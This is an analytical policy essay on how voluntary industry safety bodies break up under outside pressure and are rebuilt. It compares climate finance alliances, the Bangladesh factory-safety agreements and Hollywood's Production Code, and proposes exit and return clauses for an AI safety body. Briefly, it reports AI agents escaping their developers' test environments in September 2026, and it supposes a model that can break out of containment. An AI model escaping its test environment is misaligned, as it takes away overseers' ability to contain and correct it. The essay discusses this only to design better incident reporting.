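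The example of three unequal firms helps to explain why an outsider might fight a compulsory body harder than a voluntary one. Firm C gets 0.50 while A and B restrain themselves voluntarily, but −0.25 if it has to restrain itself too. A law that forced it to join would leave it 0.75 worse off, so it would give up as much as 0.75 to block the law. If A and B would stop restraining themselves without the law, C would get 0 by blocking it, and the law would leave C only 0.25 worse off. Companies like C may therefore have a stronger reason to oppose government backing when the sponsors are willing to continue without it.

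Meta, with its advertising income, may resemble C. Nvidia has a different interest, since slower development could reduce orders for its chips. But for both companies, self-interest and conviction support the same position, so the dispute cannot show which motive mattered more. Huang has dismissed warnings about human extinction as unscientific and opposed new AI regulation, according to Fladgate. He has also said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down rather than release unsafe products.

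Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the voluntary White House accord, which is consistent with their earlier opposition to a regulator. People planning a body with legal powers should expect that some companies willing to make a public promise will oppose turning it into law. The planners could seek those companies' agreement before publishing a draft, for example by offering a longer timetable or a say in how the tests are designed.

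### When pressure keeps members together

Whether outside pressure splits a body depends on which members bear it and what leaving would change for them. In the pair with gains of 0.4 and 0.2, a penalty of 0.3 drove B out because B could avoid it by leaving. Suppose instead that both firms suffer the penalty whether they stay or leave. B then stays, because leaving would lose it the benefits of cooperation and put it at −0.3 rather than −0.1.

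An outsider can also punish companies for not cooperating. If the government imposed the 0.3 penalty only on companies that left, B's gain from staying would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The same threat can therefore break up a body or hold it together, depending on what a company has to do to avoid it.

After Three Mile Island, a nuclear operator that left INPO would still have faced public distrust and would have had trouble with its insurer. Australia's proposed rules for every frontier developer could have a similar effect, since a company can't escape them by leaving a voluntary body. The rules would strengthen the body further if membership helped companies comply.

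The incidents of September 2026 put most leading developers under suspicion at once. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, even though they were competing for the same customers.

Under shared pressure, companies agreed more on the general aim than on particular duties. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown even though Meta had confirmed a failure of its own. Fladgate also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI safety institute for testing before release, the first time this has happened with a major model. A company can support industry-wide restraint while declining a particular inspection, so public endorsements alone are weak evidence that pressure has united companies.

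Members can also split if an outsider offers relief to individual companies. Texas did this by closing its reviews of banks after they left NZBA. If a government promised faster approvals or new contracts to any developer that abandoned a joint testing rule, members that had faced a common threat would each have a reason to leave first. A body's designers should therefore watch for separate deals, even when all members seem to face the same pressure.

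Two outsiders can push a developer in opposite directions. While federal officials resisted new AI rules, California's governor ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies and a way to shut down rogue models. A developer that left a safety body to please federal officials might face closer scrutiny in California. If staying would cost it $100 million in federal business and leaving would cost it $70 million in sales to cautious customers, its net financial incentive to leave would be only $30 million.

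Members can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to compensate any member an outsider singles out. This works best against an outsider that can do only limited harm, such as a customer with one contract to cancel. A government, by contrast, may respond by increasing the penalty. In the pair, A would have just enough to compensate B for a penalty of 0.3 on each of them, but not for one of 0.4.

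A notice period would also help. If NZBA had required six months' notice, Goldman Sachs would have remained a member until June 2025, and the other banks would have had time to negotiate before deciding whether to follow. But Goldman would have remained exposed to pressure from American officials for those six months. An AI safety body could reduce that problem by suspending a departing member's public role immediately while requiring it to report incidents until the notice expired.

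## Rebuilding a body after a split

What would bring a company back to a safety body depends on why it left. If it objected to one rule, it may return once that rule changes. But if it left because a government threatened its contracts, it will probably stay away until the threat ends, no matter how much the body relaxes its rules.

### Five ways to rebuild

The remaining members have five main choices, which they can combine:

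- They can keep the same duties and carry on with fewer members. The rules keep their force, but customers may move to the companies outside.
- They can lighten the duties to win back the old members. The most committed members may then leave, and the old ones may not return.
- They can hand the body to a neutral host, such as a university or an international organisation. This helps if members distrusted whoever ran the body, but not if outsiders object to what it does.
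- They can create separate tiers, so that a company can exchange warnings, for example, without accepting audits. More companies can then take part, though many may choose the lowest tier.
- They can replace a pledge with a legal contract. This makes it harder to leave, but also harder to persuade companies to sign.

The earlier example of five equal firms helps compare the first two choices. A firm that delays for a month gives up 1 unit, and every firm, including that one, gains 0.4. If three members keep the full duty, they delay for three months in total. If the body instead halves the duty to win back all five, they delay for only two and a half months in total.

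Halving the duty also halves a firm's gain from leaving, from 0.6 to 0.3, so all five will stay only if membership brings another benefit worth at least 0.3, such as a better reputation with customers. The five would provide more restraint than the three strict members only if they kept more than 60% of the original duty, and the other benefit would then have to be worth more than 0.36.

Lighter duties look better when the danger depends on how careful the least careful developer is. If attackers will use whichever model has not been tested, two weeks of testing by all five firms may protect the public more than a month of testing by three.

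### The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative

Thirty asset managers, which invest money for pension funds, insurers and savers, launched the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) in December 2020. They promised to support investment in line with net zero emissions by 2050. By early 2025 the initiative had more than 325 signatories with over $57 trillion under management, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Investor Coalition Hits Pause After BlackRock Exit*.

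Republican officials in the United States claimed that such promises broke antitrust law, as they had claimed about the bankers' alliance. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025. It managed about $11.5 trillion, a fifth of the signatories' total.

NZAM suspended its work within days. It stopped tracking what signatories did and removed the commitment, their names and their targets from its website, as Insurance Journal's *Investor Climate Group Suspends Activities After BlackRock Exit* (2025) reported. This may have prevented a rush of exits, but it ended shared monitoring of the managers that wanted to continue.

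After a review, NZAM relaunched on 25 February 2026 with seven commitments instead of ten. The table compares the original text, *The Net Zero Asset Managers Commitment*, with the new commitments listed in mallowstreet's *NZAM relaunches with softer commitment statement* and the rules in NZAM's current *Frequently asked questions*.

| Subject | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goal | Net zero by 2050 or sooner | The global net zero goal, without a date |
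| Interim targets | For 2030, consistent with a fair share of a 50% global cut in carbon dioxide | "Near-term" targets, with periodic reviews |
| Assets covered | A share that should rise to 100% | No such aim among the seven commitments |
| Influence on companies | A clear policy on voting and on escalating disputes | A strategy to support companies in addressing material climate risks |
| Lobbying | Must support the net zero goal | Must not undermine the commitments |
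| Reporting | Annual reports and a climate plan, submitted for review | A public plan and annual reports |
| Failure to act | Removal for not reporting, after a warning and a further year | Encouragement to "implement or explain" |

NZAM says it removed the references to 2050 to reflect "diverse jurisdictional realities". This explanation is reasonable but limited, since some governments have set later dates. The new text also makes every commitment subject to managers' legal duties to their clients. The original had a similar qualification near the end, so NZAM is partly right to say, in its account of the review, that it moved an old limit to a more prominent place, though critics could regard the limit as a loophole. Dropping the 2030 targets and the aim to cover all assets matters more.

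The softer text did not bring back the largest managers. *NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that NZAM had more than 250 signatories at the relaunch, compared with about 330 before the pause, and that none of the world's nine largest managers had signed for its whole business. About 80 signatories had left in between, including Invesco, Capital Group and HSBC. In the week of the relaunch, Vanguard settled a lawsuit by Republican states for almost $30 million and agreed that neither it nor its American subsidiaries would join any initiative that advocates emissions targets. While that settlement lasts, Vanguard's American business cannot rejoin NZAM unless NZAM drops its targets.

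Some American companies took part without committing their headquarters. Bloomberg Law's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) reports that the European and UK entities of T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management signed, and ESG Dive reports that State Street's European entities did too. This can work for investments, because a European subsidiary manages its own clients' money, but it would work badly for AI, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it everywhere.

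Some clients also wanted managers to stay. According to NZAM's relaunch statement (2026), more than 50 pension funds and other asset owners, with $3.7 trillion between them, publicly called on managers to take part. NZAM also republished signatories' old targets unless they asked for a review, so many individual promises remain stricter than the new text. But nothing in the text will stop managers from gradually replacing those promises with weaker ones. ShareAction, a campaign group quoted in Net Zero Investor's *Net zero sometime NZAM scraps 2050 target*, warned that clients would find it harder to tell serious managers from the rest.

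### The insurers' alliance and its successor

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in July 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Its members promised to move the businesses they insured towards net zero emissions by 2050. Munich Re left first, in the spring of 2023, citing antitrust concerns. In May, 23 conservative state attorneys general alleged that membership was unlawful, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. By the end of July, only 11 of the alliance's 30 members remained.

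On 25 April 2024, UNEP closed the alliance and opened the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero. *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* (Jessop, 2024) described the forum as having weaker membership requirements. The forum develops methods for voluntary targets and for plans to reach net zero, but does not commit its members to a result.

UNEP chairs the forum, whereas an executive of the French insurer AXA had chaired the alliance. UNEP's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024) also lists lawyers from three firms and a consultative group of 16 insurance regulators, including California's. A neutral chair and competition lawyers make it harder to accuse the members of secretly agreeing whom to insure. The regulators can object early, but their involvement does not give the members legal immunity.

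These changes did not win back the insurers that had left. Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* names seven: Munich Re, Allianz, Aviva, AXA, SCOR, Swiss Re and Zurich. Only Aviva is on the forum's founding list, and it is unclear whether Aviva had left the alliance. The alliance had 30 members. UNEP announced the forum as a group of 46 organisations, but only 19 of them were insurers or reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). The others were regulators, universities and campaign groups.

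### The factory-safety agreements after Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 people, most of them young women who made clothes for Western brands. Within months, the brands set up two separate bodies to inspect their suppliers' factories.

European companies led the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with trade unions that 220 companies eventually signed. Most American retailers refused to join because they feared open-ended legal liability, according to *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018). Walmart, Gap and others formed the 29-member Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no comparable liability clause and no unions on its board.

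Both bodies inspected factories, required repairs and told members to stop buying from factories that refused. Inspectors found that 97% of the Accord's factories lacked a safe way out in a fire, and nine in ten lacked an adequate fire alarm.

The Alliance, the weaker agreement, did not produce clearly worse repairs. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reported that by 2018 factories had fixed about 84% of the problems under the Accord and 90% under the Alliance. The Alliance's final report put its rate at 93%, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. These rates are hard to compare because each body counted its own repairs. The Alliance had also cut off 168 suppliers, compared with the Accord's 96, although it covered far fewer factories. Its rate would have risen if it dropped those suppliers' unfinished repairs from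 its totals.

The Accord's legal contract made more difference to the brands themselves. In 2016, the unions took two brands to arbitration, claiming that the brands had not enforced repair deadlines or agreed terms that let suppliers afford the work. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, as Anner (2018) recounts in *Binding Power*. Unions could not have done the same to the Alliance's members, whose agreement had no comparable liability clause.

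The contract also helped the work continue. The Alliance closed in December 2018, as planned, and its members set up a smaller follow-up programme. The Accord's members and unions negotiated a new agreement in 2017, before the old one ran out, so inspections did not have to stop. By March 2018, two months before it took effect, 121 companies had signed the new agreement. They made up about 55% of the Accord's members but bought from 79% of its factories. About 190 companies eventually signed, though this number is worth checking against the Accord's own list.

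The new agreement was broader than the old one. It required safety committees and training in every covered factory, including training on workers' right to form unions. Its members could also extend the programme to related industries such as spinning and footwear.

The Accord still had to give up some control. Bangladesh's government and factory owners wanted foreign inspectors out, and in 2020 a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions. In 2021, brands and unions signed a new binding contract, the International Accord. Walmart and Gap joined neither the 2018 agreement nor the 2021 one. The dates and signatories need checking against the Accord's records.

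The inspections have continued through these changes. By 30 June 2026, the council covered 1,773 factories and had verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 problems, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). By March 2018, the Accord had verified repairs for 74% of about 132,000 problems. The council has since changed its method, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. It now inspects boilers too, but has verified repairs for only 13% of the problems it found in them.

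AI developers should be cautious about copying the Accord, because its members mostly imposed safety work on other companies. Repairs cost around $250,000 per factory on average, and the factory's owner usually paid. The owners depended on Western brands for orders, so they had little power to refuse. AI developers would have to delay their own models, so they would have more reason to avoid a binding contract.

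### Hollywood's Production Code

United Artists left Hollywood's trade association because of a particular rule. The association had adopted the Production Code in 1930 to control what films could show, and from 1934 its staff reviewed scripts and gave approved films a seal. Releasing a film without the seal could bring a $25,000 fine, but a greater deterrent was that the big studios owned many of the best cinemas, which would not show unapproved films.

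This deterrent weakened after 1948, when the big studios lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court and had to sell their cinemas. In 1953, United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild sex comedy, without a seal, and it sold well. Late in 1955, the association refused a seal to *The Man with the Golden Arm* because it showed drug addiction, which the code banned. United Artists left the association and released the film anyway.

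In December 1956, the association revised the code to allow films about drug addiction, prostitution and abortion, within limits. United Artists rejoined later in the decade. Because its return followed the revision, changing the rule seems to have helped, although a second film's success without a seal had also shown the other studios how little the old rule could achieve. These details come from histories of the code and should be checked against the association's records.

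The revised code did not last long. In 1966, MGM failed to get a seal for *Blow-Up* and released it through a subsidiary, which let MGM ignore the ruling without leaving the association. Two years later, the association replaced the code with age ratings. A studio could then release almost any film if it accepted the appropriate rating, which is a form of separate tiers. The ratings have lasted far longer than the code, but they mainly inform audiences and control who may see a film.

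### Do bodies return broader but weaker?

People often expect a rebuilt body to have more members and lighter duties. The table compares this expectation with the four cases, with the Accord and the Alliance in separate rows.

| Body | Time to re-formation | Share of members back | Strength of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset managers' initiative | 13 months after it suspended its work | About three-quarters, but none of the nine largest managers as a whole | Weaker |
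| Insurers' alliance | About 13 months after the first large exit | At most 19 of 30, and at most one of seven named leavers | Weaker |
| Bangladesh Accord | No gap | 55% two months before the start, with 79% of factories; more later | Stronger |
| Bangladesh Alliance | A smaller programme followed | Walmart and Gap never joined the Accord | Weaker from the start |
| Production Code | About a year to the revised code; a few years to United Artists' return | The one studio that had left | Weaker |

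The asset managers' initiative, the insurers' forum and the Production Code all came back weaker, as claimed, but mostly not broader. The initiative was smaller than before, and the forum was broader only in the kinds of organisation it included. The Production Code regained the one member it had lost.

The 2018 Accord is the exception. It started with fewer members than before and gave them more to do. Its members had an end date and negotiated before it arrived, whereas the asset managers and insurers rebuilt while under attack. The Accord's members also passed much of the cost to their suppliers. Because there is only one exception, it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

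These cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because each body had some kind of successor, though the bankers' alliance left only guidance when it closed. Still, the reasons for leaving fit the results well. United Artists left because it wanted a rule changed, and it came back after the change. BlackRock and the large insurers faced legal threats from American officials, which lighter duties did not remove.

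If Meta left an AI safety body because one of the body's tests was unfair to open models, a better test might bring it back. If xAI left because a government threatened SpaceX's launch contracts, weakening the test would probably reduce protection without bringing xAI back. The other members would do better to keep the test and make it easy for xAI to return after the threat had passed.

### Writing exit and return into the founding text

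A safety body can survive an exit more easily if its members agree what will happen before anyone wants to leave. For an AI body, the aim should be to keep incident reports and audits going even when a member gives up its vote and its public role. The founders could take these steps:

1. Write separate contracts for incident reports, for audits, and for standards and voting. A developer that rejects a new standard can then leave the third contract without leaving the other two.
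2. Name every company in the group that each contract binds, including any subsidiary that trains or releases a frontier model. Otherwise a developer could do what MGM did with *Blow-Up*.
3. Give each contract a fixed term, such as three years, and start talks on renewal a year before it ends.
4. List the duties that continue after an exit. A developer that leaves could have to finish any audit already under way, keep other members' secrets, and report serious incidents for a year involving models it released as a member.
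5. Offer suspension as an alternative to leaving. For up to a year, a member under outside pressure could give up its vote and stop using the body's name while still reporting incidents and accepting audits.
6. Have an independent host run the reporting system, with a year's money paid in advance. A vote to suspend the body should not stop the reports.
7. Set the terms of return. A returning developer would accept the current rules, disclose serious incidents from its absence and pass an audit within 90 days. It would get its vote back six months later.
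8. Change the rules only at scheduled reviews, except to fix an urgent danger or obey a court. A company then cannot demand a weaker rule as the price of its return.

Suppose a developer in such a body comes under pressure from a government in March and asks for suspension. It loses its vote that day and no longer appears as an active member, but the auditor still finishes testing its latest model in April. In June, the developer finds that the model can break out of its test environment and reports this through the host. The other members check their own models the same week. If the pressure ends in October, the developer passes an audit by January and votes again in July. If it leaves for good, it keeps reporting on the old model for another year.

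If the body had instead followed the asset managers' approach, it would have stopped monitoring everyone in March, and the other members might never have received the June report.

Steps 4 and 5 work only if members already have firm duties. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows companies to share information but doesn't require them to, so extending it after an exit would add very little. The planned Standards Authority had not settled its membership rules in late 2026, so its sponsors could still include these clauses from the start.

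The founders would also have to make the clauses enforceable without frightening companies away. AI developers could use arbitration, as the Accord did. But American retailers stayed out of the Accord because they could not tell how much they might owe. A contract that capped damages and listed what an arbitrator could order would reduce that fear. Reports from a former member should contain only technical safety information, because that company would still be a competitor.

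If a government banned a developer from sending reports to a private body, the developer would have to stop, whatever its contract said. The founding text could require it to tell the host about the ban, where the law allowed, and to send its reports to a public agency instead. The other members would then at least know that they were no longer getting its warnings.
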